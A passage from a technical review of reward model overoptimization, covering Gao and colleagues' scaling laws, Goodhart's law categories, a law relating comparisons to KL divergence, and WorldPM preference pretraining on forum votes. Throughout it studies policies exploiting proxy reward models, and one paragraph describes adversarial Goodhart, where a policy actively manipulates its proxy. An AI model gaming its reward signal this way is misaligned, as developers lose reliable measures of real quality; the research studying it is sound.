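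Most of Gao's reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When the group added one, it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The group warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1122 Elo points when the coefficient that keeps the policy near its starting point was reduced from 0.1 to 0.002, which suggests that strong regularization mostly prevented useful improvement over this range.

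### Reading the coefficients through Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide it into four kinds, and Gao and colleagues use two of them to interpret α and β.

Regressional Goodhart corresponds to the simple noise model used earlier to relate accuracy to best-of-n gains, in which the gold score rises by less than the proxy score but never falls. Gao's group associate it with α. Since proxy scores are roughly linear in d, they measure it as the difference between the proxy's slope and α.

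In the extremal kind, optimization produces responses unlike those in the training data, where the relation between the proxy and gold scores weakens. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The group attributes β and the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to this kind. On this reading, the decline in β with size means larger proxies are more robust to unfamiliar responses.

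The noise model implies a testable value for α. Under best-of-n, the gold gain is the gain from a perfect reward model multiplied by the correlation ρ between proxy and gold scores. If the gold scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, α should be about 1.3ρ. A proxy with 75% accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 by the arcsine formula given earlier, so its α should be about 0.9. If α departed from 1.3ρ across proxies of different accuracy, noise alone could not explain the difference.

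There are good reasons to doubt that the two kinds separate so neatly. In the noise model, the best rescaling multiplies the proxy score by approximately the fraction of its variance that comes from the gold score, which makes the proxy and gold slopes about equal. Any large difference that remains after this recalibration must have another cause. For reinforcement learning, α is also the gold score at 1 nat, not the slope at the origin, and it changes with the arbitrary choice of unit for KL divergence, so it can hardly measure one kind of error by itself.

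A reader on LessWrong, the forum where Gao and colleagues had presented the paper, similarly objected that there was no reason why the effects should be so neatly separable. The reply was that at least part of the regressional kind can be cleanly separated, but the rest is "a bit blurry". This seems about right, but the fall in β is still good evidence that larger proxies withstand more optimization, whatever the mix of causes.

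The other two kinds, causal and adversarial Goodhart, play a smaller part. Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality without causing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer does not make it informative. Gao's group expect this kind to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the laws may break down for policies that can. Their largest policy had 6 billion parameters and dates from 2022, so the warning applies to extrapolating the laws to current models.

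### Newer experiments that vary proxy size

Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results on WebGPT's question-answering task. However, no published study seems to have refitted α and β against parameter count with current models. The newer gold-model experiments either cover too few sizes or measure something else.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. It repeats most runs with eight random seeds, which shows run-to-run variation much better, but two sizes that differ by little more than a factor of two cannot establish a trend. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model is about 17 times the size of even the largest proxy, which should reduce the underestimate that Gao's group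 worried about. However, the paper's law is a function of the number of comparisons, not of parameters.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* covers the widest recent range of sizes, using a 32-billion-parameter gold model to label creative-writing pairs for proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Overoptimization also occurred in this study. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter proxy that reasons before its verdict, the proxy's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1971 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings use separate scales, so only their directions are comparable.

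Larger proxies generally helped in this study, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and proxies that output only a verdict, the average gold rating of each run's five best checkpoints was 1467 with the 4-billion proxy, 1513 with the 8-billion one and 1630 with the 14-billion one. Among proxies that reason first, the 14-billion one scored lower than the 8-billion one (1437 against 1488). Each configuration was trained only once, so the reversal may be due to chance.

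The study does not fit the gold rating against KL divergence, because the surviving KL data had been smoothed in a way the researchers could not fully reconstruct. For verdict-only proxies, the effect of size has the same direction as in Gao's results, but the study cannot establish whether β still falls with the logarithm of size. Refitting the coefficients would require a family of proxies spanning several doublings, a much larger gold model and unsmoothed KL measurements for every run.

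## Gold reward model experiments: scaling with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons while keeping the same gold reward model. They did this with only a 12-million-parameter proxy for reinforcement learning, but used the full grid of model and dataset sizes mentioned earlier for best-of-n.

### Almost no learning below 2,000 comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a loss close to that of random guessing, and optimizing against them hardly raised the gold score. Above that threshold, all proxies improved with more comparisons, and larger ones generally improved faster. But larger proxies did not pass the threshold much sooner. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup.

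The threshold may exist because training on a small dataset ends before the optimizer has taken enough steps. The group tested this by training some proxies for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons and others for one epoch on 8,000, so that both took the same number of steps.

| Different comparisons | Passes | Validation loss | Improvement on a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.6861 | 0.0070 |
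| 2,000 | 4 | 0.6839 | 0.0093 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.6549 | 0.0383 |

Three extra passes over the data lowered the loss by 0.0022, while 6,000 new comparisons lowered it by 0.0313, about 14 times as much. The extra passes made no difference to the gold score. The proxies were therefore limited by the amount of comparison data rather than by training steps. Even the best of these losses is poor. A calibrated proxy with a loss of 0.6549 ranks at most 64% of pairs correctly, and one with a loss of 0.6861 ranks at most 56% correctly.

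### Reusing the same comparisons

Repeated passes over the same data barely helped Gao's proxies, but they can harm larger reward models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that several passes quickly overfitted its 6-billion-parameter reward model and visibly worsened the validation loss. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass. Cohere's team instead made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples and then trained on about 350,000 high-quality ones.

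Smaller models seem to tolerate repeated passes over the training data better. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Gao's setup with open models and trained proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters for five passes. The difference may arise because larger networks can memorize their training data more easily, but the teams also used different data and learning rates.

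Coste's group found a more productive way to reuse comparisons. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and scored each response either by the lowest of the five scores or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-12,500, this raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy, and by about 75% when the group deliberately mislabeled 25% of the comparisons. A policy gains less from exploiting one proxy's errors if the other four don't share them. The ensembles also helped when the group varied the size of the training set, so a developer can combine them with more data. The group did not fit a law to the effect of dataset size.

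### A law for comparisons and KL divergence

Gao's group fit their overoptimization laws at different dataset sizes, but α and β changed less regularly with the number of comparisons than with the number of parameters. They gave no formula for either coefficient as a function of dataset size.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a different kind of law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Instead of modelling the whole curve of gold score against KL divergence, they ask how much gold score a policy can gain at best, given M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. Their answer is that the gain grows as

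√min(log M, K)

up to constant factors. If K is the smaller quantity, more comparisons do not help, because the policy cannot move far enough to use them. If log M is smaller, more optimization does not help, because the comparisons do not identify any better responses.

The theory behind the law treats optimization as a choice from a large pool of responses. It assumes the responses' gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing the scores. Each response is then available with probability p, regardless of its score, and the policy uses the labels to pick one of the available responses. The gain is the expected gold score of that response minus μ.

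### Why the gain is limited

The first half of the proof concerns KL divergence.

1. The starting policy chooses without regard to the gold score R, so R is normal and the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive t.
2. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity f under the optimized policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy.
3. Setting f = t(R − μ) and dividing by t gives the limit from the previous section, which is σ√(2K) at its tightest.

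Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the √K limit for any rewards with sub-Gaussian tails, not only normally distributed ones. Sub-Gaussian tails mean that extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution would allow.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the limit with an exact result for a policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. The gain depends on the sum of the KL divergences between the starting and optimized policies in both directions. For normal scores, the two divergences are equal and the gain is exactly σ√(2K). The first half of the proof therefore cannot be tightened for a policy with access to the gold scores.

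The second half concerns the comparisons.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. Because scores are independent, the labels reveal nothing about any other response. Its expected score is still μ, so picking it gains nothing.
3. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, the amount by which the best available compared response exceeds μ, or zero if none does.
4. On average at most 2pM compared responses are available. The largest of several positive numbers is no greater than their sum, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).
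5. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t then gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

This limit would apply even to a policy with access to the exact gold score of every compared response. The limit is the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which grows very slowly because high draws are rare.

To show that a policy can come close to the limits, Aouad's group compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking of them. The policy takes a random subset of up to e^K available ranked responses and picks the best. For large M and K the gain is approximately

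σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M))))

The logarithm here is roughly half the one in the upper limit, so the gains in the two results can differ by a factor of up to about 1.4.

With noisy labels, the group rank responses by their share of wins and prove that the ranking error eventually becomes negligible. But the proof is very loose. By a rough calculation with the experiment's noise level, it guarantees a gain that grows with M only beyond 10⁴⁰ comparisons. For smaller datasets, the proof relies on the label of a single pair, which gives the same gain for any M. The real ranking error is surely much smaller than the bound, but for noisy labels the evidence at realistic dataset sizes has to come from the experiment.

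### Setting the KL budget

The law implies that a developer should increase K in proportion to log M and no further. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the rule also gives the number of samples to draw.

The useful limit on K depends heavily on the unknown constants. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 1, it lies between log(p√(2M)) = 5.0 and log(1 + 2pM) = 9.9, which corresponds to between about 380 and 54,000 samples. The rule is more helpful for adjusting a budget that already works. If a developer collects ten times as many comparisons, the useful K rises by between 1.2 and 2.3 nats, which justifies drawing between three and ten times as many samples.

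Gao's data show that setting K equal to log M would be a mistake. At best-of-1,000, K is 5.9 nats, so if the limit were exactly min(log M, K), comparisons beyond the first 370 would add nothing. But the proxies only started to improve at about 2,000 comparisons. The version with √(2M) fits better because, for p = 1, more data can help up to about 68,000 comparisons.

The theory also leaves out overoptimization. Its proxy assigns each response the best possible estimate of its gold score given the labels, so any policy's expected proxy score equals its expected gold score. In the theory, exceeding the useful K is therefore only wasteful, but in Gao's experiments the gold score falls after its peak. A developer unsure of the constants should therefore start near the lower end of the range and check the results before optimizing further.

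### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with their 70-billion-parameter gold model and the three proxy sizes mentioned earlier, all from the Qwen3 family. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from users of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. The group split each set of 600 into 300 pairs, which the gold model labelled. The group then trained the proxies for a single pass on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

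For each proxy, the group then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They also reweighted the same 8,192 responses by the exponential of the proxy score. This method, called exponential tilting, approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce, but they did not train any policies.

In a second set of runs, the gold model's scores determined only the probability of each label. As a result, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, mostly on pairs with similar scores.

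The group fitted a + b·f(M) to the peak gain for four choices of f. The table shows the R² for some of the settings.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | noiseless | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
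| 4 billion | noiseless | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M. With noiseless labels, the smallest proxy also shows no sign of Gao's threshold. The ten models in that fit are evenly spaced in √(log M), so about three of them were trained on 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If those three had gained nothing and the rest had followed a perfect straight line, R² would have been 0.96 instead of 0.992. Better pretraining since 2022 may have lowered the threshold. With noisy labels, the fit is about as poor as it would be if the curve started flat, but other irregularities could have the same effect.

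### How strongly the data favour the square root

The group's paired tests could not separate √(log M) from log M for the smallest proxy, where adjusted p-values ranged from 0.39 to 1.0, compared with 0.002 for the 4-billion proxy under tilting. These tests account for variation between the 128 evaluation prompts, but not for how much the result would change if the group retrained the proxies with another random seed.

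The difficulty is that √(log M) barely changes over the range. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same amount again would take 1.2 billion comparisons.

The fitted curves also have a free intercept a, which weakens the test of the theory. The intercept lets the curve start at any height, so only its shape counts as evidence. Without the intercept, the law would make the more demanding prediction that 600 comparisons give 71% of the gain from 300,000 (2.53/3.55 ≈ 0.71).

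Even the shape has serious rivals that the group did not test. All four functions have fixed exponents and grow without limit. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a power law with a free exponent, or one that approaches a ceiling, such as

gain = G − B/M^c

Two theoretical results together suggest that the gain levels off at a ceiling. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by an amount that shrinks only as ε^(2/3), where ε is the typical error of the reward model. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, which assumes a reward built from a fixed set of features, ε falls as M^(−1/2). Combining the two rates suggests a shortfall proportional to M^(−1/3). Aouad's theory has no such ceiling because every new response has an independent score, so there is always a chance of finding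 a better one.

For the smallest proxy, a curve with c = 0.054 differs from √(log M) by at most about 0.2% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve with an exponent of one third would bend far too sharply to fit these results, because 74% of its rise comes before 13,400 comparisons, the midpoint of the range on a log scale, compared with 54% for √(log M).

The 4-billion proxy levels off faster. If random scatter around √(log M) had lowered R² to 0.970, the fits for √M and M should have had R² values of about 0.79 and 0.56, but the reported values are 0.721 and 0.476. A curve with a ceiling and c = 0.2, sampled at the same ten dataset sizes, gives 0.985, 0.971, 0.717 and 0.478 for the four functions in the table, close to the reported 0.970, 0.963, 0.721 and 0.476. This calculation uses only summary statistics and doesn't prove that the gain has a ceiling, but it suggests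 that √(log M) levels off too slowly to fit the largest proxy.

Limited optimization could produce the same pattern. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to only 8.0 nats, and a good proxy may reach its peak gold score beyond that. The recorded gain would then stop rising because the group drew too few samples, as the law predicts when K is too small. Drawing more samples for the largest datasets would show which explanation is right.

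The choice of curve affects how much a developer would expect to gain from collecting more comparisons. At 300 million comparisons, a thousand times the largest dataset, √(log M) predicts an additional gain equal to 85% of the rise between 600 and 300,000, while the curve with c = 0.2 predicts 30%.

### More comparisons also meant more prompts and more training steps

Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the gain came from more comparisons or more varied prompts.

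Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, separated the effect of the number of questions from that of the number of solutions per question, using reward models for mathematics. One series of training datasets used all 11,000 questions and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from one eighth of them. Both series include a dataset of about 55,000 solutions, with either 5 for each of 11,000 questions or 40 for each of 1,375. At equal dataset size, more questions consistently gave better best-of-n results than more solutions per question, and the advantage was larger for best-of-64 than for best-of-4. The solutions were either right or wrong, so the size of the effect may differ for preferences.

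If prompts matter as much for preferences, 300,000 comparisons from 300,000 prompts would train a better proxy than Aouad's 300,000 from 1,000. The constants a and b would then depend on the number of comparisons per prompt, and a developer could not apply them to an ordinary preference dataset, which usually has far fewer comparisons per prompt. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly guard against overfitting by averaging the losses of comparisons that share a prompt, so that each prompt contributes a single grouped update. Averaging keeps prompts with many comparisons from dominating the training, but it cannot add the variety that new prompts would.

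The number of training steps also rose with M. Each step used 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the smallest dataset took one step and the proxy with the largest took 500. With AdamW at the group's learning rate, the first step changes each weight by only about 0.00001. Gao's repetition test suggests that extra steps do not help between 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons, but that result may not apply to a proxy that has taken only one step. Some of the early rise in gain may therefore come from additional training. Smaller batches for the small datasets would have reduced this problem.

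The design also fits poorly with the theory it is meant to test. If response scores were independent, labels on separate pairs would reveal only which response in each pair was better. The winner's expected score would be 0.56σ above the mean whether the dataset contained 600 pairs or 300,000, so the gain would not grow with M. The evaluation also used new prompts, whose responses had not appeared in any comparison. The measured growth must therefore come from the proxy generalizing from the responses it was trained on to new ones.

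One way to reconcile the two is to read the "responses" in the theory as types of answer that recur across prompts, such as a worked example or a polite refusal. Comparisons on one prompt would then give information about others, but the effective number of comparisons would depend on how many types the prompts cover, which the experiment did not measure. Varying the number of prompts and the number of comparisons per prompt separately would show which number belongs in the logarithm.

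## Preference pretraining on millions of forum votes

The gold-model experiments on the number of comparisons went no higher than 300,000, and a reward model supplied every label. Question-and-answer forums hold far more pairs of answers, and people have already voted on them for free. In preference pretraining, developers train a reward model on millions of such pairs before fine-tuning it on a smaller curated set. The main study of how this scales is WorldPM, which Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University published in May 2025.

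### How votes become comparisons

Each WorldPM training pair uses a post as the prompt and two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). The answer with more votes is labeled "preferred". An answer accepted by the person who asked the question gets one extra upvote. In one pair, someone asks whether a planet that always shows the same face to its sun could have gravity. A short answer that says yes and explains why has four votes, and a long, rambling one about tidal locking has none.

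A hired labeler reads both responses before choosing, but forum readers vote on whichever answers they happen to see, so an answer's vote count depends on how many people read it as well as on its quality. Suppose the better of two answers gets six votes on average and the worse one gets four. If votes arrive independently, the better answer is ahead in about 76% of the pairs that do not tie. If the better answer arrived late and only half as many people read it, its expected count falls to three, and a label based on vote counts is right in only about a third of the pairs that do not tie.

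A reward model isn't given the time an answer was posted, so errors caused by timing act mostly like random noise, which slows learning. The model can detect an answer's length, though, and on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, longer answers get somewhat more votes. Wang's group consider this natural, since a longer answer usually took more effort and may well be better, but a reward model can also learn to favour length even when it doesn't improve the answer.

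The recipe also favours popular questions. Most StackExchange posts have a single reply and many replies have no votes, so they yield no pairs.

Wang's group tested whether a wider gap in votes gives a more reliable label by training separate models on pairs with gaps of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more votes. They report no significant differences, though their scores do vary. The model trained on the narrowest gap scored lowest on RewardBench (79.9, against 84.2 to 85.5 for the others) but highest on RM-Bench (75.2, against 71.1 for the widest gap), a benchmark that includes answers with subtle errors. These results give no sign that discarding close votes would improve scores on both benchmarks.

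### The first version, in 2021

Preference pretraining comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the Anthropic paper that also compared reward models with imitation. Askell's group used votes from StackExchange and Reddit, along with Wikipedia edits. Their StackExchange set alone held 5.8 million pairs. They gave each answer the score

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest integer

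and added 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. Answers with negative votes scored −1. The logarithm removes many close calls. Answers with 14 and 11 votes both score 4 and form no pair, whereas WorldPM would label the first one as preferred.

Preference pretraining was meant to reduce the number of human labels needed. When Askell's group fine-tuned reward models on only 500 or 5,000 comparisons, models with preference pretraining were more accurate than those without it, mainly when they had more than about 1 billion parameters.

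Askell's group found that pretraining transferred better when the model learned to tag single answers as good or bad than when it learned to rank pairs. The preference loss alone also transferred poorly, so they added an ordinary language-modelling loss. WorldPM omits that added loss and trains on ranked pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, although Wang and colleagues say that they keep to the earlier paper's "binary" approach. Neither paper tests whether tags would work better at WorldPM's scale.

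Wang's group also describe the scaling of preference pretraining as previously unexplored. This is slightly unfair, because the 2021 paper plots pretraining loss against model size, with the 52-billion-parameter model off the trend. WorldPM adds a much larger range of data and a wide set of outside tests.

### Why StackExchange, and what filtering does

The group chose the source of WorldPM's data using the experiment with 800,000 pairs per forum mentioned in the first section. The model trained on StackExchange scored highest on RewardBench and every other benchmark. The table shows accuracy on four of the others for the same 7-billion-parameter model. PPE-Human consists of choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, PPE-Objective averages five test sets with verifiable answers, and GPT-4 supplied most of the labels for RMB. For the filtered rows, the group removed every pair in which an existing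 72-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with the votes.

| Training pairs | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 76.3 | 73.5 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

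Training only on mathematics questions gave almost the same results as training on the whole forum network, even for general conversation, so what the model learns from these votes is evidently not tied to a subject.

Filtering nearly closed the gap between Quora and StackExchange, so Quora's weakness lay mostly in which answer its labels marked as better. Wang's group still decided against filtering because of a further experiment, in which they trained models only on StackExchange pairs that the filter would have discarded. Training on the most strongly rejected pairs reduced accuracy on PPE-Human to 37.3%. Reversing that model's choices would give 62.7%, about the same as a model trained on the pairs that the filter kept. The group concluded that the discarded votes express genuine preferences that run in the opposite direction, and that filtering only trains the new model to reproduce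 the preferences of the model used as the filter.

The experiment cannot support the first half of that conclusion. The filter selected these pairs because its label was the opposite of the vote, so reversing the votes reproduces the filter model's labels. We would expect a mirror image whether the votes were sincere or mistaken. The second half is more convincing, but all five benchmarks, including the one with human choices, agree with the filter model on these pairs, so the discarded votes are wrong labels for a developer who cares about those benchmarks.

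### The training run

For the main sweep, the group collected as many StackExchange pairs as they could, about 15 million (30 billion tokens). They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for a single epoch of 1,536 steps, with about 10,000 pairs per step. They did one run per model size and used its checkpoints as the points on the data axis, as Bai's group did in its helpfulness sweep. Using checkpoints this way is valid if the learning rate is constant.

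Here the learning rate was constant only after a warm-up over the first tenth of training. It was still rising at every checkpoint before about 1.5 million pairs, so any improvement in that period mixes the effect of more data with that of larger steps. Only the last 3.3 doublings, from 1.5 to 15 million pairs, are free of this problem. The Alpaca Eval peak at 0.6 million pairs, described earlier, falls inside the warm-up.

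A smaller experiment in the appendix has a similar problem. The group trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 256 steps with batches of 2,500 to 40,000 pairs and found that larger batches worked better. But the run with the largest batches also used sixteen times as much data as the run with the smallest, so the improvement may come more from the extra data than from the batch size.

### Three patterns on outside tests

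Wang and colleagues measured Bradley–Terry loss on twelve test sets, none from forums, and sorted the sets into three kinds. Adversarial tests contain answers that look good but have inserted errors, miss the point or leave something out. Objective tests have verifiable answers in coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Subjective tests record the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators (the HelpSteer2 dataset) or GPT-4.

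| Tests | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3) | loss falls | loss falls | loss falls |
| Objective (6) | no improvement on any | weak fall on two, rise on some harder ones | loss falls on all six |
| Subjective (3) | no fall | no fall | no fall |

The adversarial result, which held at every model size, is the most useful in practice because policies exploit this kind of weakness during optimization.

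On the objective tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on MBPP-Plus (short programming problems) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Its loss rose on HumanEvalPack (another coding test) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The group call this pattern emergent, meaning that an ability appears only in larger models. Three model sizes are too few to show whether the ability appears suddenly or gradually between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

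The group had also altered one of these tests. After noticing volatile results on MBPP-Plus, they found that Claude 3 Haiku's correct answers were usually shorter than its incorrect ones (length and correctness had a correlation of −0.62), so they removed that model's answers. This was reasonable, and it probably weakened the reported trend, since a reward model that was becoming less biased toward long answers would have improved on them automatically.

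### Is the decline a power law?

Wang and colleagues describe the falling losses as power laws, but they report no exponent, loss floor, error bars or goodness of fit in the main text or appendices, so the claim rests on how the plots look. The main plot has a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a straight line on it means a log-linear trend unless the vertical axis is logarithmic too. Over three or four doublings, a power law with a small exponent would look the same as a log-linear trend. The evidence supports a steady decline in loss with more data, but a developer could not use it to calculate the loss at 150 million pairs.

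There is even less data to fit for model size, since the sweep has three sizes and a power law with a floor has three constants.

Two of the filtering experiments give a rough idea of the slope. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 and then 2 million unfiltered StackExchange pairs. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 71.7% to 72.4%, about half a percentage point per doubling of the data. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on RMB but rose by 1.5 on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. Gains this small and uneven would have to be confirmed with repeated runs before fitting a curve.

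### Could the reward scale explain the rising losses?

The losses in the main plots are uncalibrated, so some of the increases may come from growing margins, which can raise the loss even while the ranking improves. The effect is strongest on tests where accuracy is close to chance. The 7-billion-parameter reward models in this study score about 56% on GPQA even after fine-tuning, so the rising loss there is weak evidence that training on votes made them worse.

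The scale is unlikely to explain the contrast between model sizes. In the appendix, Wang's group correct all the test sets for style, which also involves refitting the scale, and report that the main trends stay the same. On some safety tests, accuracy itself fell late in training, which a change of scale cannot cause. The group suspect the cause is growing caution about harmless questions that look dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

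### Why subjective tests did not improve

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat subjective results to style. Early in training, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models favored longer answers more than the voters did. On validation pairs where the longer answer had won, accuracy started at 82% and stayed there, while on pairs where the shorter one had won, it started at 57% and climbed slowly. As the models' preference for length weakened, their choices moved away from those of judges who like long answers. To correct for this, the group predicted each test label from the score difference and the differences in length, lists, headers and bold text, which in effect gives every reward model the test set's style preferences. With this correction, the 72-billion model beat the 7-billion one on Chatbot Arena choices but remained slightly behind on GPT-4's. The correction made little difference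 on the trained annotators' labels. More training pairs still brought no improvement on any of the three sets. The group leave this as an open question, but suspect further conflicts between forum votes and the judges' preferences.

Label noise alone is not a sufficient explanation. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs matched 62.8% of Chatbot Arena choices. The 72-billion-parameter model reached 68.3% after fine-tuning on curated comparisons, without any style correction, so higher agreement was possible but training on forum votes did not produce it. A conflict of tastes seems the more likely cause, although differences over length and formatting are only part of that conflict.

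Later evidence on creative writing supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests reward models on pairs of texts that differ in appeal but not in grammar, factual accuracy or other objective qualities. Reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, close to chance, and 27-billion-parameter models did worse than 7-billion-parameter ones. Models that reasoned in writing before judging reached 81.8%. These were existing models with different training data, so the result does not test WorldPM, but it suggests that adding parameters does little to improve judgments of taste when the training signal does not reflect taste.

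### The sudden drop near 12.6 million pairs

During the 72-billion-parameter run, the training loss fell slowly until about 12.6 million pairs and then dropped abruptly, while the gradients spiked and quickly settled. Wang's group call this a "moment of epiphany" and infer that the model had learned a more general representation of preference. A curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would have overestimated the training loss at 15 million, because smooth scaling laws don't predict abrupt drops.

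There are more ordinary explanations. The data may have become easier at that point, for example if the pairs were not in fully random order. Answers may also have recurred in different pairs, which would let a large model memorize which ones had won before. Or the optimizer may have passed through a brief instability and reached a better solution, which is close to the group's proposal but need not involve a new representation.

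The paper's other results give little support to the idea that the model found a much better representation at 12.6 million pairs, where the drop occurred. If it had, we would expect a visible jump in the best-of-256 results on Arena Hard or in the fine-tuning gains. But the Arena Hard results stopped improving at about 10 million pairs, and the fine-tuning gains were already substantial from the checkpoint at 5 million. A second run with the pairs in a different order would help show whether the data caused the drop, because if so, the drop would move or disappear.

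### What the votes add after fine-tuning

Preference pretraining can still be useful for subjective work despite a flat loss on subjective tests, because fine-tuning can correct the model's subjective preferences while keeping its other abilities. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, with and without WorldPM training, on three datasets: HelpSteer2 with about 7,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback with 100,000 and RLHFlow with 800,000. They call all three human preference datasets, although a language model produced UltraFeedback's labels.

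The table averages the group's style-corrected accuracies over 18 reward-model tests, giving each test equal weight.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B without WorldPM | 7B with | 72B without | 72B with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 comparisons | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| 100,000 comparisons | 76.7 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| 800,000 comparisons | 78.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 |

With WorldPM and 7,000 comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as it did with 800,000 comparisons and no WorldPM. The 72-billion-parameter model came within a point of its own score with 800,000 comparisons and no WorldPM. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so these results don't show how many forum votes can replace a curated label, but they confirm at a much larger scale what Askell's group found with 500 and 5,000 comparisons.

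The benefit of preference pretraining shrinks as curated data grows. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the average gain fell from 3.3 points to 1.4 and then 0.3. With the largest curated dataset, pretraining lowered 7 of the model's 18 scores. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 86.2% on RM-Bench mathematics, for example, and from 60.5% to 60.0% on RMB's harmlessness test. Some of these changes are too small to matter. The fall from 85.7% to 84.5% on RM-Bench's chat test amounts to three comparisons, since the reported percentages imply a test set of 258.

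Pretraining with WorldPM helped most on tests with right answers. After fine-tuning on 7,000 comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 69.3% on RM-Bench coding with WorldPM and 60.8% without it, and 78.8% against 70.5% on MBPP-Plus. On Chatbot Arena choices, the gain was 1.9 points. The group says that the larger model benefits more on objective tests, which is true for the two smaller fine-tuning datasets. But with 800,000 comparisons, the average objective gain was 1.6 points for the 7-billion model and 0.8 for the 72-billion model. Perhaps the larger model had already learned from the curated data most of what it could learn from votes.

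The style correction also understates one benefit of WorldPM. It uses the test labels to adjust for each model's length bias, which a developer can't do when training a policy. On OffsetBias, an adversarial test, the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons scored 78.9% without WorldPM and 86.6% with it after the correction, a gain of 7.7 points. Before the correction, the scores were 63.8% and 82.4%, a gain of 18.6 points. WorldPM had removed much of a length bias that a policy trained with the model would otherwise have learned.

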